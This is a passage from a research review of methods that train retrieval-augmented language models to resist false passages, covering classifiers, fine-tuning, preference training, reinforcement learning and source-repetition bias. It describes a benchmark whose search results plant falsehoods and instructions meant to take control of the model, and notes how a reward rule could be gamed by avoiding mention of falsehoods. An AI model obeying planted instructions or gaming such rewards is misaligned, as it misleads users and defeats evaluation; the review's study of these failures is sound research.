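The classifier raised FiD's accuracy by 4 to 6 points when some passages were false and barely lowered it when none were. GPT-3.5 gained about 4 points at each level of false passages, but it also gained 3.1 points when no passages were false. Much of its gain on this test may therefore come from the changed prompt rather than from detection.

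The FiD results also depend on a favourable setup. Hong and colleagues trained a separate model for each share of altered passages they tested, using the same share in training. They argue that a developer could estimate the right share by sampling the web. That would be difficult, because the share varies by topic and someone would have to check the sample.

The test is also harder than the percentages suggest. The program could alter only passages that contained the correct answer, about half of the total. At the 35% level, it altered three quarters of those passages, so false answers outnumbered correct ones by about three to one. If it chose passages independently, a question with three passages that originally contained the correct answer had a 42% chance of losing it from all three. The model would then have to answer from memory, even with a perfect classifier.

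### Machine-written falsehoods

Swapping names produces clumsy text, so Hong and colleagues built a second dataset, MacNoise. They asked language models to rewrite each passage so that it still addressed the question but no longer supported the correct answer. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the training passages and GPT-4 wrote the test passages.

In a hand-checked sample of the rewrites, 45% made local changes around the new answer, 24% replaced a name and kept the rest consistent with it, 22% changed most of the passage, and 9% added sentences to support the false answer.

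The next table shows the results on 256 questions from each of two question sets. The classifier's training used only Natural Questions.

| Question set | Model | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | FiD | 62.5 | 50.8 | 39.1 | 28.5 |
| Natural Questions | FiD trained with the classifier | 62.5 | 52.0 | 41.4 | 30.1 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 50.4 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
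| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, finding altered passages itself | 48.8 | 36.3 | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 with the classifier's verdicts | 51.2 | 37.1 | 30.1 | 21.5 |
| TriviaQA | FiD | 61.7 | 54.3 | 48.8 | 35.9 |
| TriviaQA | FiD trained with the classifier | 60.9 | 60.6 | 53.5 | 48.1 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 | 71.9 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 43.0 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, finding altered passages itself | 73.8 | 64.1 | 56.6 | 44.9 |
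| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 with the classifier's verdicts | 76.2 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 53.1 |

On Natural Questions, the verdicts raised GPT-3.5's score by 8.6, 6.3 and 5.5 points at the three levels of false passages. But GPT-3.5 made most of that gain even when it had to find the false passages itself, which it did about as well as flipping a coin for every passage. It flagged about half of the false passages, and 18% to 38% of the passages it flagged were false, depending on the level. The warning that some passages were wrong probably raised the score by making GPT-3.5 rely more on its memory.

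On TriviaQA, the verdicts helped more than the warning alone, especially at the highest level, where GPT-3.5 scored 53.1% with them and 44.9% without.

### What the classifier misses

The classifier was much better than GPT-3.5 at finding the rewritten passages in Natural Questions. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that were false, was 96% to 98%. Its recall, the share of false passages that it flagged, was 63% to 69%. At the 35% level, this means it wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of the genuine passages, so it rarely cast doubt on true information.

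The low recall is a bigger problem when a prompt contains several falsehoods. Suppose three of five passages are false and the classifier has a 65% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the results are:

| False passages missed | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| One | 44% |
| Two | 24% |
| All three | 4% |

Nearly three quarters of prompts with three false passages would still contain at least one that the classifier missed. This estimate assumes that the misses are independent, which they probably aren't, because three passages about the same question may be difficult for the same reason. But even if the classifier always caught all three or none, it would miss all three 35% of the time.

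A false passage that the classifier misses may also do more harm than it would in an ordinary prompt, because the added line instructs GPT-3.5 to base its answer on the unflagged passages.

This helps explain why the verdicts weren't enough at the 35% level. GPT-3.5 scored 21.5% on Natural Questions with them, but 32.0% with no passages. On TriviaQA, it scored 64.1% from memory, which was higher than its score with the verdicts at either the 25% or 35% level. When false passages are this common, a system would do better to skip the search, at least for questions the model can often answer from memory.

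These results are for models from 2023, and a current model might recognise more of the falsehoods by itself. The calculation for missed passages applies to any detector with the same recall.

### Three tests of transfer

Hong and colleagues tested whether the classifier still worked when the questions, the writer of the falsehoods or the kind of edit changed.

To test on new questions, they trained on Natural Questions and tested on TriviaQA, with swapped names in both. The classifier still improved FiD's answers. The classifier's recall was 58% to 59%, somewhat lower than on Natural Questions, and its precision was 80% to 94%.

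To test the classifier on falsehoods from a different model, the researchers used the MacNoise passages, training it on falsehoods by GPT-3.5-turbo and testing it on ones by GPT-4. The high precision on Natural Questions shows that the classifier could handle text from a stronger model. But both models followed nearly the same instructions, so their falsehoods may have had much in common. Recall fell further when both the model and the questions changed. On TriviaQA, with 15% of passages rewritten by GPT-4, the classifier found only 42% of the false ones.

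The change in the kind of edit was the hardest. Hong and colleagues compared classifiers trained on swapped names, on machine rewrites and on both, and concluded that a classifier needs to train on both kinds of falsehood together to handle both. This is discouraging for developers, who can't collect examples of every way a passage might be false.

### Shortcuts from clumsy edits

The classifier may have learned signs of editing rather than signs of falsehood. One altered passage says that Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret with his wife, Gaye Raymond, and then describes how "Raymond" felt embarrassed when buying lingerie. The program had replaced the real founder's full name, Roy Raymond, but not his surname where it appeared alone, so even a reader who knows nothing about the company can see that something is wrong.

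Another passage describes the "between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season", because the program replaced one date with another. In the sample Hong and colleagues checked, 27.5% of the name swaps clashed with the surrounding text, while none of the machine rewrites did.

A model that learns to spot these clashes has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data for the wrong reason. It would miss a false passage that is consistent and might reject a true passage with a copying error. The program can also produce wrong labels. If it replaces "Samuel Clemens" with "Mark Twain", the passage is still true, but the training data marks it as altered.

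The TriviaQA result is too weak to support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that their classifier doesn't rely on shortcuts, because the same program altered the TriviaQA passages and left the same kinds of clues. The need for joint training suggests that the classifier does rely on shortcuts.

Test accuracy can't show which of two rules a model has learned if both give the same answers on the test. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial documents in which a fact changes. The correct value was always both the most recent one and the only one that appeared just once, so either rule would find it. All 75 of the small models scored at least 99.9% on new documents of this kind.

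Liao and Liang then edited the documents so that the most recent value was the repeated one, and measured whether this moved the models towards the old value. In one setup, three models trained identically except for the random seed moved towards the old value on 10%, 48% and 98% of documents. The same training recipe had produced models that responded to repetition in opposite ways, and the ordinary test couldn't detect this difference.

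MacNoise removes clashes between names, but it probably adds other clues. The rewrites average 123 words, compared with 106 for the name-swapped passages. All four original passages printed in the paper break off mid-sentence, as if cut to a fixed length, while the rewrites of the Buffalo Bills and Victoria's Secret passages end with complete sentences. The instructions also specified "a completely different style" from the original. A classifier could therefore do well by flagging tidy text. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written passages can still contain artificial patterns.

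The Bills rewrite has a more serious problem. The question asks when the team last won its division, and the reference answer is 1995. GPT-4's supposedly false passage correctly says that the Bills won it in 2020 with a 13–3 record, then beat Indianapolis and Baltimore in the playoffs. The passage contains a leftover error about how often the team had reached the playoffs, but its answer is more current than the reference answer. A model trained on examples like this would learn to reject correct, updated information.

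Developers could remove many of the clues by having the same language model rewrite the genuine passages without changing their facts. Style, length and tidy endings would no longer separate true passages from false ones. Developers would still need to check the facts in both sets, as the Bills example shows.

### Fine-tuning the answering model directly

Later methods drop the separate classifier and train the language model that writes the answer. Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) built 1,653 examples for *Finetune-RAG* from legal documents, scientific papers, news and other texts. Each example has a question, a genuine passage and a fictitious one that GPT-4o wrote. The prompt doesn't label either passage, and the target answer uses only the genuine one.

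Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct for just 20 steps of 64 examples each raised its accuracy on held-out questions from 77.0% to 98.2% (from 127 to 162 of 165). A version that put the passages inside XML tags got 160 right, so the format made no clear difference.

GPT-4o also judged the answers, and it counted even an incomplete answer as accurate if it added nothing to the genuine passage, so a vague answer could pass. But GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings didn't fall overall, so vagueness probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

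The more important limit is that every test example came from the same process as the training data. The model always saw one genuine passage and one written by GPT-4o, so it could have succeeded just by learning to recognise GPT-4o's writing. According to the paper, its fictitious passages may differ from real search errors, and the one-to-one pairing may not generalise.

The RbFT method of Tu and colleagues uses more varied data. It trains a model both to classify defective passages and to answer questions from them. The table shows average exact match for Llama-3.2-3B on 3,000 questions from three question sets. In the last two columns, each passage had a 40% or 100% chance of being replaced with a counterfactual one.

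| Training | Original passages | 40% counterfactual | 100% counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 32.8 | 9.0 |
| Classifying passages, plus answering from original passages | 49.7 | 41.3 | 22.7 |
| Answering from defective passages | 42.7 | 39.9 | 30.3 |
| Both RbFT tasks | 48.4 | 44.2 | 33.8 |

The full method cut the loss at the 40% level from 11.0 points to 4.2. The trained model also scored higher than the untrained model on the original passages, so the training doesn't seem to have made it discount all passages.

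However, some of that gain probably came from ordinary practice at answering questions. Tu and colleagues didn't test a model trained only to answer from the original passages, which would have shown how much. The model trained only on defective passages lost just 2.8 points at the 40% level, but it scored 7 points lower on the original passages than the model that also learned to classify them. It may have learned to discount passages in general. Adding the classification task recovered most of the difference.

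Surprisingly, the full method scored 33.8% with only counterfactual passages, higher than the untrained model's 26.5% with no passages. Better answering skills may explain part of the difference, and counterfactual passages can also contain useful facts.

In one example from Tu and colleagues, the question is where the company that took over Roden Brothers in 1953 had its headquarters. The correct answer is Montreal. The supposedly counterfactual passages mention Toronto, where Roden Brothers was in fact founded, and correctly name the buyer as Henry Birks and Sons. A model that remembers where Birks was based can use this to answer correctly. Some of the score therefore comes from using true information in the passages rather than from resisting false information.

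The fine-tuned model took about 0.2 seconds per question, the same as the untrained one. AstuteRAG took 3.4 seconds and scored lower at every level. It uses no fine-tuning and compares the passages with the model's own knowledge over several steps.

### Flaws that were not in the training data

Neither method was tested on a new kind of falsehood. Tu and colleagues varied the number of defective passages, but made the test defects the same way as the training defects. The results therefore don't show whether a model trained on invented names would notice a misleading statistic or a quotation taken out of context, or resist a real attacker. Jiang and colleagues cite the gap between training data and real use as a weakness of trained methods in general.

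Other recent work tests transfer to new questions, but mainly with irrelevant passages. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on HotpotQA and tested them on three other question sets. Training with randomly chosen search results worked about as well as more complex methods. On TriviaQA, for example, it gave an F1 of 69.5, compared with 68.2 for training on passages chosen for containing the answer.

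Ding and colleagues also found that the choice of training passages mattered less for a newer model. When they trained and tested on TriviaQA, the best of four selection methods beat the worst by 7.4 points for Llama-2-7B but by 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. A better model may need less help ignoring irrelevant text, but not necessarily less help with false passages, which can look like the evidence it should use.

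Two methods from 2026 teach models to filter passages by relevance, but neither teaches them to spot a relevant passage that is false. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first trains a model to write nothing when the passages are irrelevant, then to extract the useful parts of mixed ones. This raised average accuracy on seven question sets from 60.1% to 66.3%. *ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning and keeps HotpotQA out of training to test transfer. Its model sorts passages into "golden", "inconsequential" and "irrelevant", so it has no category for a passage that answers the question with a falsehood.

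## Do preference training and reinforcement learning work better than imitation?

Most of the methods so far work by imitation, which trains a model only on good answers. Preference training gives the model a good and a bad answer to the same question and teaches it to favour the good one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones.

In the most direct comparison, preference training beat imitation by 5.5 percentage points on average, but the two tied on the question set whose false passages came from people. The evidence for reinforcement learning is weaker because, although it improved results in several tests, none compared it with imitation on equal terms.

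### An argument for each side

Huang and colleagues, who proposed situated faithfulness, also developed a training method, Confidence Reasoning Direct Preference Optimization (CR-DPO). The model writes two arguments about the same passage and is trained to prefer the one that reaches the correct answer.

One of their questions asks which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years. Suppose the model correctly answers "Chicago" and the passage gives Philadelphia. The researchers tell the model that its answer is correct and the passage is deceptive, and ask it to explain why. They then tell it the opposite, and it argues for Philadelphia. When the model's answer is wrong, they use a true passage instead, so the preferred argument is the one that accepts the passage.

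At test time the model receives the question, its own earlier answer, the passage and the passage's answer, but no such hints. It has to reason to a conclusion.

As in Pan's data, the good arguments justify an answer that the prompt already reveals. But CR-DPO also includes a fluent argument for the wrong answer, so the model can't succeed just by learning to sound reasonable.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns each pair into a training loss:

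−log σ( β [ log( πθ(*y*⁺) / πref(*y*⁺) ) − log( πθ(*y*⁻) / πref(*y*⁻) ) ] )

Here *y*⁺ is the good argument and *y*⁻ the bad one. πθ is the probability that the model being trained gives a text after the prompt, and πref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β scales the difference, and Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1.

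Before training, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If the good argument becomes ten times as likely as it was and the bad one a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49. The loss depends only on how much the good argument's probability has changed relative to the bad one's, so it can also fall when both become less likely, as long as the bad one's probability drops by a larger factor. Huang and colleagues guard against this by adding an imitation loss on the good argument, so CR-DPO combines preference training with imitation.

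### What CR-DPO gained and what it cost

Situated faithfulness is the average of a model's accuracy when given true passages and its accuracy when given false ones. A model that can answer a share *m* of the questions from memory can score at most (1 + *m*)/2. Llama-3-8B could answer 47.4% from memory across six question sets, so it could score at most 73.7%.

With the same reasoning prompt, the untrained model scored 53.5% and the model trained with CR-DPO scored 62.4%. The average gain was 10.4 points on the four question sets used in training and 5.9 on the two unseen ones, FreshQA and ClashEval. The table gives accuracy with true passages, then with false ones. The "ordinary prompt" tells the model to use the passage and answer directly.

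| Question set | No passage | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning, untrained | CR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7 | 89.8 / 9.7 | 86.4 / 43.8 | 87.5 / 71.6 |
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 96.0 / 12.0 | 86.7 / 34.0 | 85.3 / 61.0 |
| PopQA | 43.0 | 98.3 / 14.3 | 82.7 / 33.7 | 89.3 / 42.7 |
| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 87.3 / 12.0 | 76.3 / 23.0 | 76.3 / 36.0 |
| FreshQA (unseen) | 32.7 | 91.3 / 2.7 | 66.0 / 19.0 | 70.0 / 29.3 |
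| ClashEval (unseen) | 19.3 | 88.0 / 10.7 | 79.0 / 11.3 | 86.3 / 13.3 |

CR-DPO raised average accuracy from 27.5% to 42.3% with false passages and from 79.5% to 82.5% with true passages, relative to the untrained model using the same reasoning prompt. The training therefore improved discernment and didn't simply make the model more suspicious.

CR-DPO compares less favourably with the ordinary prompt. Its accuracy was 32 points higher with false passages but 9 points lower with true ones. On these averages, the ordinary prompt would give more correct answers if more than about 77% of passages were true. On the two unseen sets, CR-DPO's situated faithfulness was only about 1.5 points higher than the ordinary prompt's. Its accuracy with true passages on FreshQA was 21 points lower, which is worrying because that set includes questions about facts that change quickly, and a model most needs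 its passages when its memory is out of date.

A simple rule that requires no training also came close. It uses the model's own answer when the model gives that answer a high enough probability, and the passage's answer otherwise. It scored 58.7%, or 60.8% after Huang and colleagues adjusted the probabilities using example questions from each set. Larger models may need only instructions to reason about whether to trust the passage, which raised GPT-4o's score by 24.2 points over the ordinary prompt.

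### Mistakes that people wrote

The false passages in RedditQA are real Reddit posts. Software picked out posts with factual claims, then GPT-4o flagged claims that might be wrong and wrote a four-option question about each. Human annotators checked the questions and answers against reliable sources. One poster claims that Australia permanently resettles 80,000 refugees a year, while the correct option is 10,000 to 20,000.

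CR-DPO raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy when given these posts from 43.8% to 71.6%, close to the 76.7% it scored with no passage. The test has only 176 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about seven points, but the 27.8-point gain is far larger.

RedditQA was one of the four training sets, with 5,000 examples from the same process but without the human checks. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained a version that left out those examples. Its situated faithfulness on RedditQA was 75.3%, compared with 76.7% for a similar version trained on all four sets and 65.1% for the untrained model. GPT-4o had altered most of the false passages in the training data that remained, so training on machine-made falsehoods did help with mistakes people made.

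These mistakes may be easier to detect than most, though. GPT-4o helped select them, which favours errors that a language model can recognise, and Llama-3-8B could already answer more of the questions in this set than in any other.

Huang and colleagues also replaced the posts with five kinds of machine-written falsehood, including a single sentence, an anecdote, and an encyclopedia-style article with invented citations. CR-DPO's accuracy stayed between 71.6% and 76.7% across all six styles. The untrained model's accuracy with the reasoning prompt was between 34.7% and 49.4%, and the encyclopedia style misled it most.

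A single sentence contains few stylistic clues, so Huang and colleagues conclude that the trained model checks claims against its own memory. This would also explain why training raised accuracy with false passages by only 2 points on ClashEval, where the model could answer just 19.3% of the questions from memory.

### Preference pairs can teach the wrong difference

Preference training can teach a model any consistent difference between the good and bad answers, including one the developer didn't intend. *KnowPO* (2024) describes such a problem with answer length. The model's answers from memory were longer than its answers from the passages, so it learned to prefer long answers. It then relied on memory and neglected the passages. The remedy was to match the lengths of the two kinds of answer.

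Preference training against one kind of source can also make a model rely more on another. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained a vision-language model to prefer the factual answer over one that a misleading image supported. The model followed misleading images less often, but for one order of presentation it relied even more on text. A developer who trains a model to reject forum posts, for example, should check whether it now relies more on news articles.

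### Rewarding answers that avoid planted falsehoods

Reinforcement learning requires someone to write a rule for scoring answers, but not the good and bad answers themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built the SelectBench dataset to train a model this way. It has 1,300 cases for training and validation and 325 for testing, all based on questions that take several facts to answer.

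The model first calls a search tool, which returns the same prepared text whatever the query. The text contains the evidence for the right answer along with planted material, such as a false summary, outdated information, or an instruction that tries to take control of the model. The basic reward has three levels:

- −1 if the model doesn't use the tool, adopts a planted falsehood or follows a planted instruction
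- +1 if it uses the tool, gives a correct and complete answer, and adopts none of the planted material
- 0 for anything else, such as a wrong answer that avoids the planted material

Long outputs also lose up to one point.

The model makes eight attempts at each question. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt scores +1, three score 0 and four score −1, the adjusted scores are about +2.0, +0.5 and −0.9. Training makes attempts with positive adjusted scores more likely and those with negative ones less likely. In this group, it would therefore encourage some wrong answers because they avoided the falsehood.

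Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B twice, once with a phrase-matching program as the judge and once with a DeepSeek language model. They tested both versions with the phrase-matching program. "Strict success" means a correct, complete answer with none of the planted material.

| Of 325 test cases | Original model | Trained with program | Trained with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete answers | 276 | 276 | 282 |
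| Correct, but with a planted falsehood | 203 | 193 | 196 |
| Strict successes | 73 (22.46%) | 83 (25.54%) | 86 (26.46%) |

The gains of 3.1 and 4.0 points could be due to chance. On its own, the larger gain has a *p*-value of 0.024, meaning that a difference at least this large would be unlikely if training had no effect. But Chen and colleagues made nine comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would have a small *p*-value by chance. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, the values were 0.691 for the program and 0.217 for DeepSeek, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the result could differ with another run.

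Neither trained version resisted planted instructions better than the original model. The original followed them in 14 of the 275 cases that contained one, while the trained versions followed them in 18 and 16. But the DeepSeek version performed almost exactly as before on ordinary HotpotQA questions, so the training didn't make it noticeably worse at using genuine passages.

### Why correct answers fail the test

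The original model answered 85% of the test questions correctly, but only 22% of its responses passed. The planted falsehoods account for the whole gap. Of the 276 correct answers, 203 were marked as adopting a falsehood, and the other 73 passed.

Many of those 203 responses may not have adopted a planted falsehood. The program checks only the visible answer for correctness, but searches both the answer and the model's reasoning for planted falsehoods. It does not count a falsehood if a word such as "not" appears within the four words before it, or if a word such as "wrong" or "false" comes just after it.

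In the museum example, suppose the planted falsehood is the 5 p.m. closing time. A model might reason, "The forum post gives 5 p.m., but the museum's own page gives 6 p.m.", and correctly answer "6 p.m." Under the rule as described, this response would fail, but it would pass if the model had written "5 p.m. is wrong".

The test therefore does not distinguish mentioning a falsehood from believing it. The correct answers suggest that the planted material rarely misled the model, so the true success rate could be much higher than 22%. The number of correct answers is a more reliable measure of whether training helped, and it rose by six at most.

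The same problem arises when the program sets the rewards. A model can earn a higher reward by never mentioning the false passage, even if comparing the passages openly would lead to better answers. CR-DPO trains for nearly the opposite behaviour, since its good arguments discuss the false claim in detail before rejecting it.

### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning also has trouble with hard questions. If every attempt at a question gets the same reward, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question. This may happen often with a convincing false passage, because the model could accept it in every attempt. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a theoretical result that links the resources this kind of training needs to how often the original model produces a good response.

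In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to make better use of failed attempts. They trained models on conflicts between passages and on conflicts between the passages and the model's memory. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. When one kind of conflict produced weaker training signals than the other, ReCon returned to recent questions of that kind on which all five attempts had failed. It chose a failed attempt in which the model was unsure and relatively close to the right answer, then restarted it from a point where the model's uncertainty jumped.

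For Qwen2.5-7B, ReCon scored an F1 of 82.8 on the ConflictBANK test, up from 76.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Starting its extra attempts from the beginning gave only 77.5, so the choice of restarting point mattered. On RAMDocs, a test of conflicting documents that wasn't used in training, ReCon scored 58.7 and ordinary reinforcement learning scored 53.3. Ma and colleagues' main results don't include a model trained by imitation, so they show only that one form of reinforcement learning can beat another.

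### Agreeing with the evidence or judging it

A reward can also teach a model to trust its passages more. Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, reward models for agreeing with the evidence they receive, using heart diagnoses and bar exam questions. The total reward is:

format + correctness + 2 × agreement

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The format part is 1 if the output has the required structure. A separate language model measures agreement by estimating whether the evidence supports or contradicts the model's reasoning.

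This works well when the evidence is sound. In the heart test, the share of Llama-3.2-3B's diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the evidence rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. But if the only relevant passage is false, the reward can be higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one. A model that follows the passage to a wrong answer can score 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, while one that rejects it and answers correctly may score only 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

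Tamo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the evidence is reliable and doesn't check it. That assumption is reasonable for a patient's own records, as it was for the company chatbot's price list. SelectBench suits an open search better because it rewards the model for choosing between good and bad evidence, though its scoring rule needs improvement.

A third option is to reward the model for admitting that it doesn't know. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, use DPO to teach a model when to abstain, meaning to decline to answer. Their method emphasises conflicts between memory and passages, but the training pairs don't teach the model to abstain because of a conflict:

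| Model knows the answer | Passages contain the answer | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | Correct answer | Errors from the passages, or "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | Correct answer | Wrong answers, or "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Any answer, even the correct one |

The model should abstain only when neither its own knowledge nor the passages contain the answer. If it knows the answer and the passages point to a different one, abstaining counts as a mistake. There is also no separate category for passages that contradict one another, where abstaining might be the best response. Most of the bad passages in the main tests lack the answer, so they are irrelevant rather than false.

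Shin and colleagues do give more weight to training examples with a high conflict score. They add two small components to the model to estimate which row of the table applies, one using the question alone and the other using the question with its passages. The score is high when one component predicts that the passages contain the answer and the other predicts that they don't. But both components train on the same correct label, so if both were always right, the score would be zero even when the passages contradicted the model's memory. The score therefore measures disagreement over whether the passages contain the answer, rather than conflict over the answer itself.

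When the passages lacked an answer that Qwen3-8B knew, the model gave that answer 60.6% of the time after training with ERA, compared with 38.0% after training with an earlier method that also uses preference training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equal, at 50.4% with ERA and 51.0% with the earlier method.

### Comparisons with imitation

Huang and colleagues came closest to a fair test by replacing DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the good arguments while keeping the questions and passages the same. The table gives situated faithfulness for versions with one pair of arguments per question.

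| Question set | Untrained | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.4 | 59.4 | 68.4 |
| PopQA | 58.2 | 53.7 | 65.4 |
| Natural Questions | 49.7 | 48.2 | 54.9 |
| RedditQA | 65.1 | 76.8 | 76.7 |
| FreshQA (unseen) | 42.5 | 52.2 | 53.4 |
| ClashEval (unseen) | 45.2 | 46.0 | 50.4 |

DPO beat imitation by an average of 5.5 points, and on three of the six sets, imitation did worse than no training. Huang and colleagues suggest that imitation ties the model too closely to one line of reasoning. But DPO had no advantage on RedditQA, and its lead on the two unseen sets averaged only 2.8 points.

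The comparison isn't quite equal because DPO trained on both arguments, so it had about twice as much text for each question. Huang and colleagues also report training settings only for their best DPO model, and the same settings might not suit imitation. Removing the written reasoning from DPO lowered performance by 7.5 points on average, more than replacing DPO did, so the format of the answer may matter more than the training method.

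A smaller test found no advantage for DPO over imitation. *RPO* (2025) reports LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on PopQA when every retrieved passage was wrong. The model scored 18.6% without fine-tuning, 19.5% after imitation and 19.3% after DPO. It scored 23.5% after a version of preference training with an extra term for the quality of the retrieved text.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared all three kinds of training, each starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B. They measured how often the model followed a counterfactual passage over a fact it knew, which is the opposite of discounting. Averaged over four runs, DPO (preference training) raised this rate by 9.2 points and imitation on conflicting passages raised it by 6.3. Two forms of reinforcement learning raised it by 0.6 and 1.7 points.

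These differences don't show which method works better, because the recipes also differed in data and amount of training. DPO trained on 4,500 pairs for three epochs, while imitation trained on 1,500 examples for two. Four of the five reinforcement learning recipes rewarded something other than following the passage. The fifth rewarded following it, but gained only 0.8 points in a single run.

A lack of successful attempts doesn't fully explain reinforcement learning's poor results. Gupta and Gupta first used imitation to make the passage's answer appear more often in the model's attempts, but adding reinforcement learning then raised the rate by only 0.1 points.

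Reinforcement learning did better than imitation in Tamo and colleagues' tests. On heart diagnoses, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's F1 from 37.0 to 54.5, compared with 49.1 for imitation and 38.7 for DPO. But DPO had less information to learn from, because its preference pairs reflected only agreement with the evidence, while the reinforcement learning reward also included correctness.

None of these studies uses the same data and computing budget to compare how well all three methods teach a model to discount false passages. SelectBench could have supported such a test. Chen and colleagues built 650 of its cases as corrections to imitate and 455 as preference pairs, but they removed the written answers before training. If researchers restored those answers, they could train one copy of a model by each method on the same questions. They would need to score each copy on whether its answers treated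 the planted falsehoods as true, not on whether it mentioned them.

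## Does a trained model follow the source or the number of repetitions?

Few passages on the open web have a credibility label, but many name a source. Models without this fine-tuning respond to source names, and most favour official sources over individuals. However, showing a weak source's claim twice often reverses that preference. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect of repetition in one small model, but didn't teach it which sources are right.

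### Measuring a preference for a source

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used fictional people, places and organisations so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each prompt has two tables that differ in one fact. For example, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other gives 14 August 1987, and the model has to choose between them. They presented each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders because many of the models favour one position.

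The sources are invented too. One table might come from the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" and the other from a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505. These names indicate the type of source without bringing in a real outlet's reputation, which could affect the results.

A model may lean towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the source, so Schuster and colleagues measure how far the source names change its choice:

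preference = *P*(first answer, with sources) − *P*(first answer, without sources)

Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 55% when neither table names a source, and 70% when the first table names the registry and the second names the social media user. The model's preference for the registry on this pair is then 15 percentage points. The reported figures are averages of this preference over all pairs.

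### Official sources come first

Eleven of the 13 models preferred governments and newspapers to named people and social media users. The combined ranking put governments first, newspapers second, and named people and social media users last. The ranking stayed the same with different answer labels, a reworded instruction, and a prompt that drew less attention to the sources.

The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues relabelled the circulation figures as article IDs, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just responding to large numbers.

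Gemma-3-4B's preference for governments over social media users fit the ranking but was weak, at only 3.4 points. Schuster and colleagues later fine-tuned this model.

Asking the models directly which of two sources was more credible gave 195 comparisons across 15 kinds of contrast. In 139, the model's stated preference matched the direction of its behaviour but was stronger. In 38, about one in five, the two were opposed. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured tables from younger people over those from older people, but said older people were more credible when asked. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's account of which sources it trusts.

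### One source twice or two sources once

Schuster and colleagues then gave the weaker side more support. One table came from a government source, and the competing claim came from social media in one of three forms:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
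| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

In the first and third cases, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. The third case contained no new source, yet it had almost 90% of the effect of the first. The models still preferred the government source when a second user was named but the table was not repeated. This suggests that the models switched mostly because they saw the same text again, rather than because they deferred to a majority.

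Only the third case is clearly a mistake. Two users might have reached the same conclusion independently, which would justify giving their claim more weight, or one might have copied the other.

Instructing the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition reduced the effect, but it restored the original preferences only in the largest Llama model.

### Repetition in news and web text

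Identical tables are artificial, but copied text is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. It also tested whether models believe false claims about invented people after reading short reports. The table shows the percentage of 80 claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets | Three wordings, three outlets |
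|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0 | 71 | 34 |
| phi4 | 21 | 62 | 90 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 61 | 76 | 100 |

Llama 3.2 3B ignored copies from a single outlet, although it was one of the 13 models that followed a single user's repeated table. The difference may arise because Schuster's test makes the model choose between two answers, while this one lets it reject the only claim it sees. Repetition bias measured on one task may not predict behaviour on another.

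*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) uses a natural-text dataset of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and 15,058 web documents without source names. Naphade gave models either several different documents that opposed their initial answer or several paraphrases of a single opposing document. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model changed its answer.

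| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

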